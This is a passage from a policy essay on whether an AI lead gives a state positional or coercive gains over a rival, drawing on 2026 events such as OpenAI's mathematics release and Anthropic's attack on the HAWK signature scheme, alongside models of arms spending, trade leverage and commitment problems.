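A rival's defences can't stop the leader's scientists from making discoveries, or stop other countries from admiring them. Most of the leader's gains in knowledge and status are therefore positional. The main exception is a discovery that works as a weapon, such as a way to break a rival's codes, because good defences can make it worthless.

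### Knowledge that anyone can use

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. They contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems, according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026), so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. An average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot.

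Anyone can read the papers, and many include proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. A Chinese engineer can use the theorems as freely as an American can, and one person's use doesn't limit anyone else's. OpenAI therefore gained mainly credit from the release, rather than exclusive use of the results. The release also embarrassed the company slightly, because it had to withdraw three papers the next day over a sign error.

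OpenAI did have a short head start. On 21 September, it said in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model had resolved more than 100 open problems. For the next two weeks, outsiders knew that many proofs existed but couldn't read them. A two-week lead matters little in pure mathematics, but it might matter for a result with an immediate commercial use.

OpenAI also kept the model, which is worth more than the papers everyone can read, because only OpenAI can choose the next 4,000 questions to give it. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), a panel of independent mathematicians that advised the company, warned of "a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field." AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on private models and using the results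 as marketing. OpenAI replied in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was working to release the model responsibly.

A leading state in the same position could publish its pure mathematics for the credit and keep its findings in battery chemistry secret. Its companies would then sell better batteries than the follower's companies could make. Perfect defences wouldn't help the follower, because nobody would have attacked it. The follower's engineers would have to take a battery apart or work out the chemistry themselves.

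A patent makes an invention public but gives its owner the sole right to use it for a time. *AI's Economic Winners*, a Council on Foreign Relations essay, reports that China accounted for nearly 70% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024–2025, but cautions that more patents don't necessarily mean more impact. Patents restrain a rival only where courts enforce them. A government could let its companies ignore foreign patents at home, but those companies might then be unable to sell the same products abroad.

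Publication also doesn't help every country equally, because someone has to understand the discovery first. AGMAI wrote separate advice for AI-generated papers that nobody yet understands, and it wants AI companies to help pay for the work of understanding them. A follower with many good mathematicians could do that work itself. The CFR essay cites an estimate that China produced more than 35% of the papers in top-tier journals in 2022, more than the United States or the European Union. A small, poor country would get much less from the same 722 manuscripts.

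The follower's scientists might make faster progress with the leader's AI, but they may have to show their ideas to a foreign company to use it. In September 2026 OpenAI's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in a finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes a dispute over outside mathematicians' unpublished research, which raised the question of whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Scientists in a rival country would have even more reason to ask this question.

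### The attack on HAWK

On 28 July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a scheme for making digital signatures. Computers use these signatures to check that a message or software update comes from its stated sender. HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it was a candidate for an official US standard. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The company's Claude Mythos Preview model found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the model was not an expert in this branch of cryptography.

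HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions. The secret key is a hidden way of transforming one lattice into another. Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already shown that an extra symmetry in the lattice would let an attacker solve an easier problem in about half as many dimensions, and Mythos found such a symmetry. This cut the expected work of breaking HAWK-256, a small version that HAWK's designers had provided as a target for attackers, from about 2^64 steps to about 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attack should take under four hours on a 96-core server. The larger versions, intended for real use, remained impractical to attack.

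Anthropic had shown the attack to HAWK's designers in June and had sent advance copies to the US government and companies. The designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July, the day after publication. They could have made it safe again by doubling its size, but it would then have been too inefficient to compete. Nobody was using HAWK, so no country had to change its systems. Anthropic gained credit, and after publication any country could read the warning that HAWK's designers and the US government had received earlier.

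Suppose a leading state had found the attack and kept it secret. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that HAWK had a real chance of becoming a standard, so governments and banks might eventually have adopted it. Even then, the secret would have given the leader little more than a head start in looking for a better attack, because this one weakened HAWK's full-size versions without making forgery practical.

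A stronger attack could have been worth much more. Anthropic recalls that SIKE, a candidate in an earlier US competition, turned out to be weak enough for a laptop to break in an hour. If a signature scheme that weak came into general use, a state that alone knew about the flaw could sign a false software update that a rival's power stations would accept as genuine. The state could then black out a city or threaten to. Anything it won this way would be a coercive gain, because a rival with a sound signature scheme would have been safe.

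The follower can limit this gain without knowing where the flaw is. It can require signatures from two unrelated schemes on every important update, so that an attacker has to break both. It can also search for flaws with its own AI and build its systems so that engineers can replace a broken scheme quickly.

A secret attack may not stay exclusive for long either. Green pointed out that the HAWK attack used well-known tools and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that a person reached similar results later the same week. Knowing that an attack existed may have helped that person, and Anthropic had its attack by June at the latest, so the secret might have lasted for months. But Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A government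 could hardly count on keeping such a discovery secret for the years before HAWK came into use.

Secrecy also has disadvantages for the leader. The leader gets no credit for a discovery it keeps secret. It must either let its own banks adopt a scheme it knows is weak, or steer them away and make its rivals suspicious. It must also check the discovery without outside help. Mythos took a week to find a faster attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the attack was correct.

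Secrecy determines who can use a discovery, but whether the gain is positional or coercive depends on how it is used. A secret battery recipe brings a positional gain. A secret way to forge signatures brings a coercive gain if the leader uses it against a rival, but not if the leader only uses it to find and repair weak points in its own networks. Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model broke a system already in use, and left the question open. The safety of a follower that relied on that system would depend on what someone in another country decided.

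### Why states want status

Status is a country's standing in the eyes of others. It is relative, so one country can move up only if another moves down. A leader can gain status over a rival that it can't hurt. For example, the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons did not stop Americans from reaching the Moon first. Countries also gain status by winning wars, but a leader can't gain it this way from a rival it can't beat.

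One explanation of why states want status comes from social identity theory in psychology, which holds that groups strive for a distinctive and positive identity. Larson and Shevchenko (2010) draw on this theory in *Status Seekers* to argue that China and Russia have tried to recover their standing as great powers since the suppression of the Tiananmen protests and the break-up of the Soviet Union. On this view, people value their country's status partly for itself, much as they enjoy seeing its team win.

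Other scholars see prestige projects as signals of wealth and competence. A space programme is a convincing signal because few countries can afford one. The most advanced AI models may be a similar signal, since they are also very expensive to build.

Musgrave and Nexon offer a more political explanation in *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean*. They argue that a leading power needs others to accept its leadership, and that the achievements that earn acceptance change over time. In the nineteenth century, for example, great powers gained status from colonies. A leading power that falls behind in something others consider important may spend heavily to catch up, even when it expects no military or economic return.

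Their modern example is the Apollo programme. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. By 1959 the US Information Agency judged that people in Latin America and Africa considered the two countries about equal, and that Indians thought the Soviet Union led the world in science. In April 1961 Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and that year President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing. Kennedy and his advisers thought Apollo a colossal waste in direct economic and military terms, but Kennedy believed that continued failure in space threatened American leadership. Muir-Harmony, in *Project Apollo, Cold War diplomacy and the American framing of global interdependence*, likewise concludes that the programme was largely a demonstration of American power.

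Musgrave and Nexon compare Apollo with the fleets that China's Yongle emperor sent across the Indian Ocean from 1405. The emperor had seized the throne from his nephew and wanted foreign rulers to acknowledge him. The first fleet carried about 26,000 soldiers, far more than a trading voyage needed. Chinese merchants already knew many of the ports the fleets visited.

Both programmes stopped once the leaders no longer needed them. This suggests that the leaders wanted status as a means to other goals, since a country that valued being first for its own sake might have gone on to Mars. The timing isn't conclusive, however, because the United States had won the race that everyone was watching once Americans had walked on the Moon.

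### What status can buy

It is easier to show that leaders want status than to show that it gets them anything. The Yongle emperor's fleets persuaded as many as 48 states to acknowledge him as their superior, but the fleets also handed out valuable goods and carried an army, so prestige can't have been the only reason. The American surveys show that Soviet successes in space changed what people thought of the two countries, but not that any government changed sides as a result.

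Small countries do sometimes make sacrifices in deference to a leading power. Musgrave and Nexon give the example of countries that sent troops to Afghanistan partly to improve their standing in Washington, which might later bring them economic or military support. The United States gained allies in the war, but only because it was rich and well armed enough to make its favour worth having. An AI leader with no money or protection to offer might gain few allies from admiration alone.

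A leading power may also get cooperation by granting status to others. The Belfer Center's *Prestige Matters*, a policy brief by Larson and Shevchenko, argues that China and Russia are more likely to help with global problems when they think it will raise their prestige. A leader could apply this to AI by treating the follower as an equal when they negotiate safety rules. The leader would give up some of its own status, but might get an agreement that it couldn't get by threats.

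Prestige might also attract talented people, though recent figures give little support for this. The CFR essay reports that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. If the past decade's trend continues, China could have twice as many as the United States by 2028. If researchers mainly wanted to work in the country with the best models, the United States should have been gaining on China. Pay, visas and family ties also affect where people work, so prestige may still have some influence.

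The usable part of the gain from status therefore looks small compared with what a leader could gain from faster growth. A government that values status for its own sake will still count it as a gain, whatever defences the follower builds.

### Does the country get the credit, or the company?

The Apollo astronauts worked for the American government and planted its flag, whereas private companies produced the AI discoveries of 2026 and put their own names on them. When AGMAI objected to the use of mathematics as marketing, it addressed AI companies, not the United States.

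Some of the credit still reaches the country, because people associate companies with their home countries. The CFR essay counts American companies' leading models among the strengths of the United States. But a government has less control over this kind of status than the US government had over Apollo. It can't easily stop a company from quarrelling with mathematicians over who deserves credit for a proof. A company may also want foreigners to think of it as a global business, particularly if it hopes to sell to governments that distrust its home government.

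### Competing on other ground

A follower that can't build the best model may still gain status another way. A review published by Air University Press describes Larson and Shevchenko's theory, which sets out three strategies for seeking status. A country can copy the leading group in the hope of joining it, try to equal or beat the group in the areas where it leads, or present an apparent weakness as a strength. The theory predicts that a country is most likely to compete when it believes the leading group will never let it in.

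A follower can turn second place into an advantage by releasing open models, which anyone can download and run. Mathematicians have complained that AI companies keep their best models private. A follower that gave every university a slightly weaker model might earn more gratitude than a leader that published 722 papers but kept the model that wrote them private. The release would help the leader little, because the leader already has a better model, but other countries could use the released model to catch up with the follower.

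A follower can also point to measures where it already does well, as China can with patents and scientific papers. Small countries can compete on AI adoption. In a Microsoft study that the CFR essay cites, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore had some of the highest shares of people using generative AI in the second half of 2025, while the United States ranked 24th.

These achievements bring status only if other countries care about them. Freedman (2025), in *Can Status Competition Save the World?*, argues that the rules of status can change, and that green energy could become a new field of competition if states tie it to the material strengths they already admire. Open models might become one too, because they show technical skill as well as generosity. But Musgrave and Nexon argue that even dominant powers usually find it easier to compete by the existing rules than to change them, and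 a follower has less influence over them. A country that gives away the second-best model will still rank second if most governments judge countries by who has the most capable one.

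## When does a positional lead become the power to coerce?

A leader that has grown rich without harming anyone can spend its wealth on weapons, or threaten to stop selling something that other countries have come to need. Either step converts a positional gain into a means of coercion. A follower's defences don't slow the leader's growth, but they have to withstand whatever the leader later buys with its wealth.

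### The price of keeping up

How much richer can the leader get before the follower can no longer afford to defend itself? Suppose the leader spends a share m of its income on the means of attack, and the follower has to spend c dollars to cancel the effect of each dollar the leader spends. If the leader is G times richer, the share of its income that the follower needs for defence is

c × m × G

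This example uses invented values of 3% for m and 0.5 for c, so defending costs half as much as attacking. If the leader is 30% richer than the follower, as it was on average in the RAND simulations where the gap widened slowly, the follower needs to spend about 2% of its income on defence. If the leader is five times as rich, the follower needs to spend 7.5%, which is heavy but bearable. If the leader is 100 times as rich, the follower needs to spend 150%, which no country can sustain.

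The answer depends as much on c as on G. With m still at 3%, the follower's burden is:

| Leader's income relative to follower's | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.4% | 2% | 7.8% |
| 5 times | 1.5% | 7.5% | 30% |
| 100 times | 30% | 150% | 600% |

The value of c varies by weapon. Once a fix for a software flaw is published, the follower can install it for almost nothing, however much the leader spent finding the flaw. Netting and dummy missile trucks cost much less than the satellites that search for real trucks. But a follower with worse AI might need several interceptors to stop one of the leader's drones, which would put c well above 1. An AI lead could therefore raise both c, through better weapons, and G, through faster growth, and the two multiply.

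The leader also chooses m and can change it. If a leader five times richer tripled its spending on attack to 9% of income, the follower's burden would rise from 7.5% to 22.5%. A careful follower has to plan for what the leader could spend in a crisis as well as what it spends now.

If the follower will spend at most 10% of its income on defence, then with c at 0.5 and m at 3% it can keep up until the leader is about 6.7 times richer. A leader growing fast enough to become 100 times richer than the follower in 20 years would reach that point in a little over eight. In practice the follower would have somewhat longer, because old weapons stay useful for years and allies can share the cost. If the leader grew only one percentage point a year faster than the follower, the follower would have nearly two centuries.

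Sytsma illustrates the extreme case with AI hardware. If a leader 100 times richer than the follower spent 10% of its income on chips and data centres, the follower would need ten years of its entire output to match one year of that spending. In the RAND model, 10% is the top of the range and represents something like wartime mobilisation. The bottom of the range is 0.3%, close to the share of world output now spent on cloud computing. At that level, the follower would need about 30% of one year's output to match the leader's annual spending.

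A government could switch data centres from designing medicines to searching a rival's networks for flaws much faster than it could turn a car factory into a shipyard. A leader with a large civilian AI industry may therefore be able to convert its wealth into coercive power before the follower has time to respond.

### A deterrent that needn't keep pace

The formula assumes that the follower has to cancel the leader's forces. A country with nuclear weapons, such as North Korea, can ignore most of those forces and threaten the leader's cities instead. The force it needs depends on how much damage the leader is willing to risk, and hardly at all on the leader's budget. If such a force costs the follower 1% of its income, it costs 1% whether the leader is twice or 100 times as rich.

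The exception holds only while some of the follower's nuclear weapons would survive a first strike. If the leader spends its wealth on tracking submarines and shooting down missiles, the follower has to pay for more decoys and missiles, and its burden starts to grow with G again. A small nuclear force is also not much help in minor disputes, so a much poorer follower might keep its independence and still lose many of them.

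A country that can deter its rival may still tire of paying to do so. In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower worried about the cost of staying far enough ahead to deter it. He wrote to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that paying this cost indefinitely "would either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government." Powell (2006) quotes the letter in *War as a Commitment Problem* to show that a state might expect deterrence to work and still consider fighting.

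In Powell's model of this choice, at least one side prefers war if the war would destroy a smaller share of the two countries' combined resources than they would otherwise keep spending on arms. Any advantage from preparing secretly and attacking makes war more attractive. In the example above, when the leader is five times richer, the two countries spend 3.75% of their combined income on arms. A nuclear war would destroy far more than that, so ending the arms spending would not justify one. A leader that thought it could disarm its rival quickly and with little loss might decide otherwise.

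Arms spending can also lead to further arms spending. In Fearon's *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (2018), two states choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The more a state spends on deterrence, the less it has to enjoy in peacetime, so attacking becomes more attractive and its rival has to arm more. The two states can agree to limit their arms, but only to the extent that neither would rather attack than keep the agreement.

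### Selling, and then refusing to sell

Wealth can also become leverage through trade, without new weapons. In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that trade can create relations of influence and even domination, because any government can stop its country's exports and imports. Liu and Yang (2024) turned this argument into a model in *International Power*. Companies first invest and place orders on the assumption that trade will continue. If a dispute then arises, one government may threaten to cut off the trade. The other can't find new suppliers immediately, so it has to concede something or retaliate. The result depends on which country needs the trade more.

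The power to coerce depends only partly on the size of the two economies. Taiwan has power over many much larger countries because they need its chips, and Germany is vulnerable to China partly because it relies on Chinese minerals that are hard to replace.

Liu and Yang then measured how much countries depended on imports from one another over about 20 years. They compared this with a database of 19 million diplomatic events, ranging from proposed meetings to military threats. When dependence between two countries became more lopsided, their governments negotiated and dealt with each other considerably more. The effect was stronger for goods that buyers find hard to replace. This is good evidence that dependence leads governments to negotiate, but it doesn't show how often the dependent one gives way.

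Their results also suggest that sellers have more power than buyers. A company that loses a customer can usually find another by lowering its price slightly, while a factory that loses its supply of an essential part may have to close. The difference could be even larger for AI. If the leader's companies don't have enough computing power to serve all their customers, they could cut off a foreign country and sell the same capacity to someone else the next day. The leader would lose almost nothing by carrying out the threat, which would make the threat easier to believe.

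Some threats depend on controlling a hub that everyone uses, such as a payment network or a cloud service. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call this "weaponized interdependence." According to *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026), an essay from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, the United States now does this openly to punish those who don't follow its wishes. Its example is a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner. The ban shows that Washington is willing to punish Europeans, but it doesn't require control of any hub.

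Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, worries about the 193 countries that have no company building the most advanced AI. His *Beware the Permanent Periphery* gives several reasons American sellers might favour American buyers. Foreign customers might use a model's answers to train a competitor, or use the model to do harm, and there might not be enough computing power for everyone.

Events in 2026 made the danger less theoretical. When Anthropic first released a Claude Mythos model in April, it approved no companies or governments outside the United States to use it. When Anthropic then planned to widen access, the US government intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. By late May, a small group of American companies had a two-month head start with the best model. The Trump administration later used export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic over cybersecurity,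 in effect cutting off access to Claude Fable 5 worldwide.

The April list gave American companies a positional gain, but it doesn't look like a threat, since nobody offered foreign governments access in return for a concession. The later case did involve coercion, but the target was Anthropic. Foreign customers lost access because of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government, and they could not have regained it by making a concession, because nobody had asked them for one.

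Such episodes could still give Washington leverage later. A government that has lost access once may hesitate to annoy the country that controls that access, even if that country never makes a demand.

A leader can't threaten to withdraw something it has never supplied. To make a rival dependent, it has to sell the rival its AI, which helps the rival grow and learn. If it refuses to sell, it protects its lead but gives up most of this leverage. It can still offer access as a reward, but an offer is weaker than a threat because a rival that refuses is no worse off than before. American controls on chips and models therefore reduce what Washington can threaten to withhold from China, while allies, which buy freely, become more dependent. As a result, trade may give the United States coercive power mainly over its allies.

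### How to need the leader less

A threat to withdraw AI is only as strong as the harm the buyer would suffer before finding a replacement. Suppose losing the leader's models would reduce a country's output by 2% until it replaced them. The country would lose about 1% of a year's output if switching took six months, but less than 0.1% if it kept other models ready and could switch in two weeks. With the faster switch, most demands would no longer be worth accepting.

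A country can't stockpile an AI service, but it can store copies of open models and buy spare chips. Spare chips are an expensive reserve because newer ones soon make them obsolete. Stored models are cheap, but they fall behind as the leader's models improve. Leicht also thought that Chinese companies were abandoning open releases, though some were still publishing open models in late 2026.

Whether a slightly older model will do depends on the job. A tax office can probably manage with last year's AI. In financial trading or cyber defence, as Leicht points out, how good a model needs to be depends on the opponent's model, so there may be no level that is good enough. A country should therefore worry most about losing access where its AI competes directly with someone else's.

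The Bennett School essay recommends that governments first identify exactly where they depend on others. It argues that a country that plans ahead has some alternative for all but a few parts of an AI system. Governments can then support open models, consider dependence when they buy AI for public services, and stop a few companies from dominating the market. The essay gives the example of Vietnam, which combines a national technology company and research on local-language models with foreign partnerships.

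Leicht warns against taking this too far. If a government makes its companies use worse domestic AI, their products become more expensive than foreign ones, and it then has to protect those companies too. Taiwan and South Korea protected their industries and later competed successfully abroad, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world. A country that shuts itself off while the rest of the world speeds up may find it harder each year to rejoin. It would be safer from a cut-off but fall further behind, so the leader would lose a coercive gain but make a larger positional one.

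Leicht proposes that countries buy the leader's AI and make sure the leader needs something from them. The Netherlands has ASML's chipmaking machines, South Korea makes the fast memory that AI chips use, and Taiwan makes the chips. Other countries can offer land and electricity for American data centres in exchange for access to the models that run there. The United States would find it hard to break such a deal without losing computing power it had already paid for. The American company could disable the models, but the host could turn off the power.

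Leicht accepts that none of these positions is permanent. The leader could use its AI to design a different chipmaking machine or to build data centres faster at home. A chokepoint that lasts a few years is still worth having if its owner invests the proceeds in the next one. Most small countries have no chokepoint and would have to depend on several suppliers competing for their business.

### What a wealth gap is worth if nobody can use it to hurt

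If a wealth gap is dangerous because the leader can convert it into force, it becomes less dangerous when the leader can't. This follows from Powell's model in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*. States in the model care about the gap when a partner could use it against them in a war. If starting a war would do any state more harm than good, the same states can accept a deal that favours the other side.

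According to *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, Powell argued in 1994 that scholars had treated a state's concern about a rival's gains as a cause when it is an effect. That concern depends partly on whether attack is easier than defence, so a follower that improves its defences can have less reason to worry about the leader's gains.

Grieco's formula, U = V − k(W − V), makes this easier to see. In the earlier example the follower gained 50 and the leader gained 200. The weight k, which measures how much the follower minds the gap, could have two parts:

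k = k₀ + k₁(1 − d)

Here k₁ measures the follower's fear that the leader will turn its wealth into force, d is the share of the leader's coercive gain that defences remove, and k₀ covers every other reason the follower dislikes being poorer than the leader. With invented values of 0.1 for k₀ and 0.4 for k₁, an undefended follower values the outcome at −25. That value rises to 5 if defences remove half the coercive gain, and to 35 if they remove all of it. The gap in wealth is the same in all three cases.

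Strong defences also make the gap less valuable to the leader. One reason to want a larger economy than a rival's is that it might one day buy a better army. If the rival's defences would defeat that army, the leader gets only comfort, prestige and whatever else the money can buy. The residual payoff is therefore smaller than it looks if part of its value came from the prospect of future coercion.

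In an exchange published by Grieco and colleagues, Grieco objected that Powell's model leaves out other important reasons for states to care about relative gains. For example, a government might want its country to be first, or fear that voters will punish it for coming second. These reasons belong in k₀, which defences don't affect. Nobody knows how large k₀ is, so we shouldn't assume that a follower would be content just because it was safe.

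The value of d also has to stay high. A country that is safe today has little reason to relax if its rival's economy will be ten times larger when its own submarines wear out. Its safety will then depend on the defences it can afford, which depend on c, m and G. A follower can reasonably treat the leader's growth as merely a disappointment if the wealth gap is modest, but with a 100-fold gap it can do so only if its deterrent still works.

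### Promises a growing leader cannot keep

The leader might try to reassure the follower by promising never to use its future wealth against it. Even if the promise is sincere when the leader makes it, no court can enforce it, and a leader that later becomes much stronger will be able to get more by breaking it. A president also can't bind the next president. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) made it one of three main explanations of why states fight wars that leave both worse off than a deal would.

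An example with invented numbers shows how the problem can start a war. Two countries now each have half of a pool of resources worth 100 a year. If they fought today, each would have an even chance of winning everything, but the war would permanently destroy a fifth of the resources. Fighting would therefore give each country an average of 40 a year, so both prefer to keep their 50.

Now suppose AI will soon raise the leader's chance of winning to 90%. Fighting will then be worth 72 a year to the leader, so it won't accept less, and the follower can expect to keep at most 28. Fighting today is worth 40 to the follower, so if it cares enough about the future, it attacks now. The leader would gladly promise to leave the follower 45 a year forever, and both would be better off than if they fought. But the follower knows that the leader will want to change the terms as soon as it can.

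In general, Powell showed that patient states will fight if

Δ(1 − w) > w

where Δ is the rise in the leader's chance of winning and w is the share of the resources that war would destroy. In the example, Δ is 0.4 and w is 0.2, so the left side is 0.32 and war follows. If war would destroy half of everything or more, the condition can never hold, because no chance of winning can rise by more than 100 percentage points. This is a reason to think that nuclear weapons make such wars unlikely, as long as both sides are sure the weapons would work.

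Defences can also prevent the war by limiting the leader's future chance of winning. If the follower could hold that chance to 60%, fighting would later be worth only 48 to the leader. The leader would then have no reason to demand more than the 50 it already has, and the follower would have no reason to attack. Neither would need to trust the other's promises. Powell (1996) similarly argues that the risk of war depends on the size of the mismatch between the division of benefits and the balance of power. A leader can grow much richer without creating this mismatch if its wealth doesn't improve its chance of winning.

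A follower that can't defend itself may also decide not to fight, perhaps because it notices the change too late. It then gives way as the leader gets stronger, and ends up with 28 instead of 50. The leader has turned its growth into a coercive gain without fighting.

A positional lead can become the power to coerce in small steps. Powell describes a model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that brings military strength. When each concession shifts the balance only slightly, the stronger state makes a series of demands, each just small enough that the weaker state would rather concede than fight. War breaks out only if a single concession would shift the balance a great deal. A leader that wanted a follower's chips, data and researchers might therefore do best to demand them a little at a time.

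Better information doesn't solve a commitment problem. Powell's example is Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, British leaders became increasingly sure that they could not satisfy Hitler with any concessions they were willing to make, and Britain went to war. An agreement between the United States and China to be open about their AI projects could prevent a war caused by false alarm, but it could also cause a war if it revealed that one country was about to become far stronger.

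However, Leventoğlu and Slantchev object in *The Armed Peace* that the theory doesn't explain how fighting would remove the problem that caused it. If the follower in an AI race seized an island today, the leader's economy would still grow just as fast, and the follower would face the same danger a few years later from a more hostile leader. War would help the follower only if it defeated the leader completely or set back the leader's AI, which is why some strategists consider sabotage instead.

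The model also assumes that both sides know how much power will shift and when, but no government knows this about AI. A follower might wait because the gap could close by itself, or attack because of a wrong forecast. A leader with no plans to coerce anyone therefore has a selfish reason to want its rival well defended, since a rival that expects to be safe in 20 years has less to fear from a bad forecast.

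## Which kind of gain dominates in plausible scenarios of an AI lead?

In most plausible scenarios, a leader would gain more from growth, knowledge and status than from threats or force. The main exception is a sudden jump that brings new weapons before anyone can adapt to them, and it could matter more than all the other scenarios. The lead at the end of 2026 amounts to a few months and has had little visible effect on national output, so it is nothing like such a jump.

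### The lead in late 2026

Most measurements of the lead compare open-weight models with the best proprietary ones. Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, so the comparison is also a rough guide to how far China trails the United States.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag by counting back to the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched its score on a common scale. When the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had come out in the intervening 29 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open models had trailed by two to six months when they came out, so the gap has not changed much since 2024.

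Other sources estimate a longer lag. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, gives an average of four months since January 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged in April that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

The gap seems to be wider in hacking, where a lead would be especially useful for coercion. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on tests of GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a British government estimate of four to seven months. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind overall by Raschka's count, but in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) it did much worse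 than the latest leading models.

These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A government that wanted to threaten a rival would use the best model it could get, released or not, so the lead that matters for coercion could be longer than the public one.

The United States is also trying to lengthen its lead. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese companies had been using chips abroad that they couldn't import. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the practice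 of training a model on another model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. If that is right, the crackdown could hurt Chinese developers. But the same report found Chinese open models in wide use across the American economy, so the United States also depends on Chinese models.

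The lead hardly shows in national output yet. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of its range over the past two years. The whole economy grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3% by the government's revised estimate, but some of that growth was spending on building AI rather than a result of using it. Even if AI had caused the entire 2.1% increase, the United States would have made a positional gain over China only to the extent that Chinese productivity grew more slowly.

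Larger gains may come later. The CFR essay cites an estimate by Anthropic, which sells AI, that the models of late 2025 could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. Over ten years that comes to almost 20%, far more than economists such as Acemoglu expect. One reason to doubt the estimate is that companies have been slow to adopt AI. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, only 7% used it significantly, and 27% didn't use it at all.

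### Five races and two uses of AI

A country that leads in AI models may not lead in using them. The five contests that Jackson describes come from Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre, and from Joel Predd. Predd is one of several writers who question whether any of these contests has a clear finish line. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre give the United States a narrow lead in innovation but consider its position in the other four contests far more precarious. They argue that China can turn commercial technology into military capability faster than the United States can, because the Chinese state requires companies and the armed forces to work together. China also installs more industrial robots than any other country. American investors prefer rich markets, which leaves room for Chinese companies to sell cheap, "good enough" systems in Africa, Asia and Latin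 America.

Only the race for military adoption brings mainly coercive gains. Spreading AI through the economy brings wealth, and dominating the world market brings sales and influence over standards. The first country to build artificial general intelligence would win prestige and a head start in the other contests. Nobody gains when safety standards fall, though a country that avoids accidents keeps more of what it has won. If the United States stays ahead in models and China in factories, their positional gains over each other will partly cancel out.

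Which races matter most depends on what AI turns out to be good for. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) contrasts a military paradigm with an economic one. In the military paradigm, AI decisively improves a country's strategy, hacking or ability to prevent nuclear retaliation, and the leader can keep its best models to itself and still get most of the benefit. In the economic paradigm, the value of a lead comes from research, growth and production, so the leader has to let its companies, and ideally its allies, use the models widely. Leicht compares the first to a race for nuclear weapons and the second to a race for oil.

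A leader can't easily pursue both kinds of gain fully. Secrecy protects a military surprise but slows the spread of AI through the economy. Selling AI to everyone brings in money, but rivals learn from the product and learn what they must defend against. Leicht adds that locking models away is worthwhile only if followers can't soon copy them, and that American chips give Washington leverage only while they are scarce.

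Leicht also describes a mixed case in which the United States guards its best models and China gives away slightly weaker ones to win customers and allies. Events in 2026 have partly followed this pattern. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), an investor predicts that open models will eventually handle 95% of companies' queries, and Mozilla's chief technology officer says that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for many routine tasks. A country with the second-best models might therefore make a large positional gain of its own.

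### Four scenarios compared

The entries in this table are judgements, not measurements.

| Scenario | Gain from threats and force | Gain from growth, knowledge and status | Which comes first | How much of the coercive gain defence could deny | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lead of months that spreads quickly | Small | Small | Both within months | Most | Positional |
| A longer lead, uneven across fields | Moderate | Moderate | Threats, in fields such as hacking | Much, if the follower protects the right things | Depends on the field |
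| A lead that compounds for a decade or more | Small at first, perhaps large later | Very large | Growth | Most at first, less as the gap widens | Positional |
| A sudden jump with military breakthroughs | Possibly decisive | Small at first, perhaps very large later | Threats | Only what existing defences can stop | Coercive |

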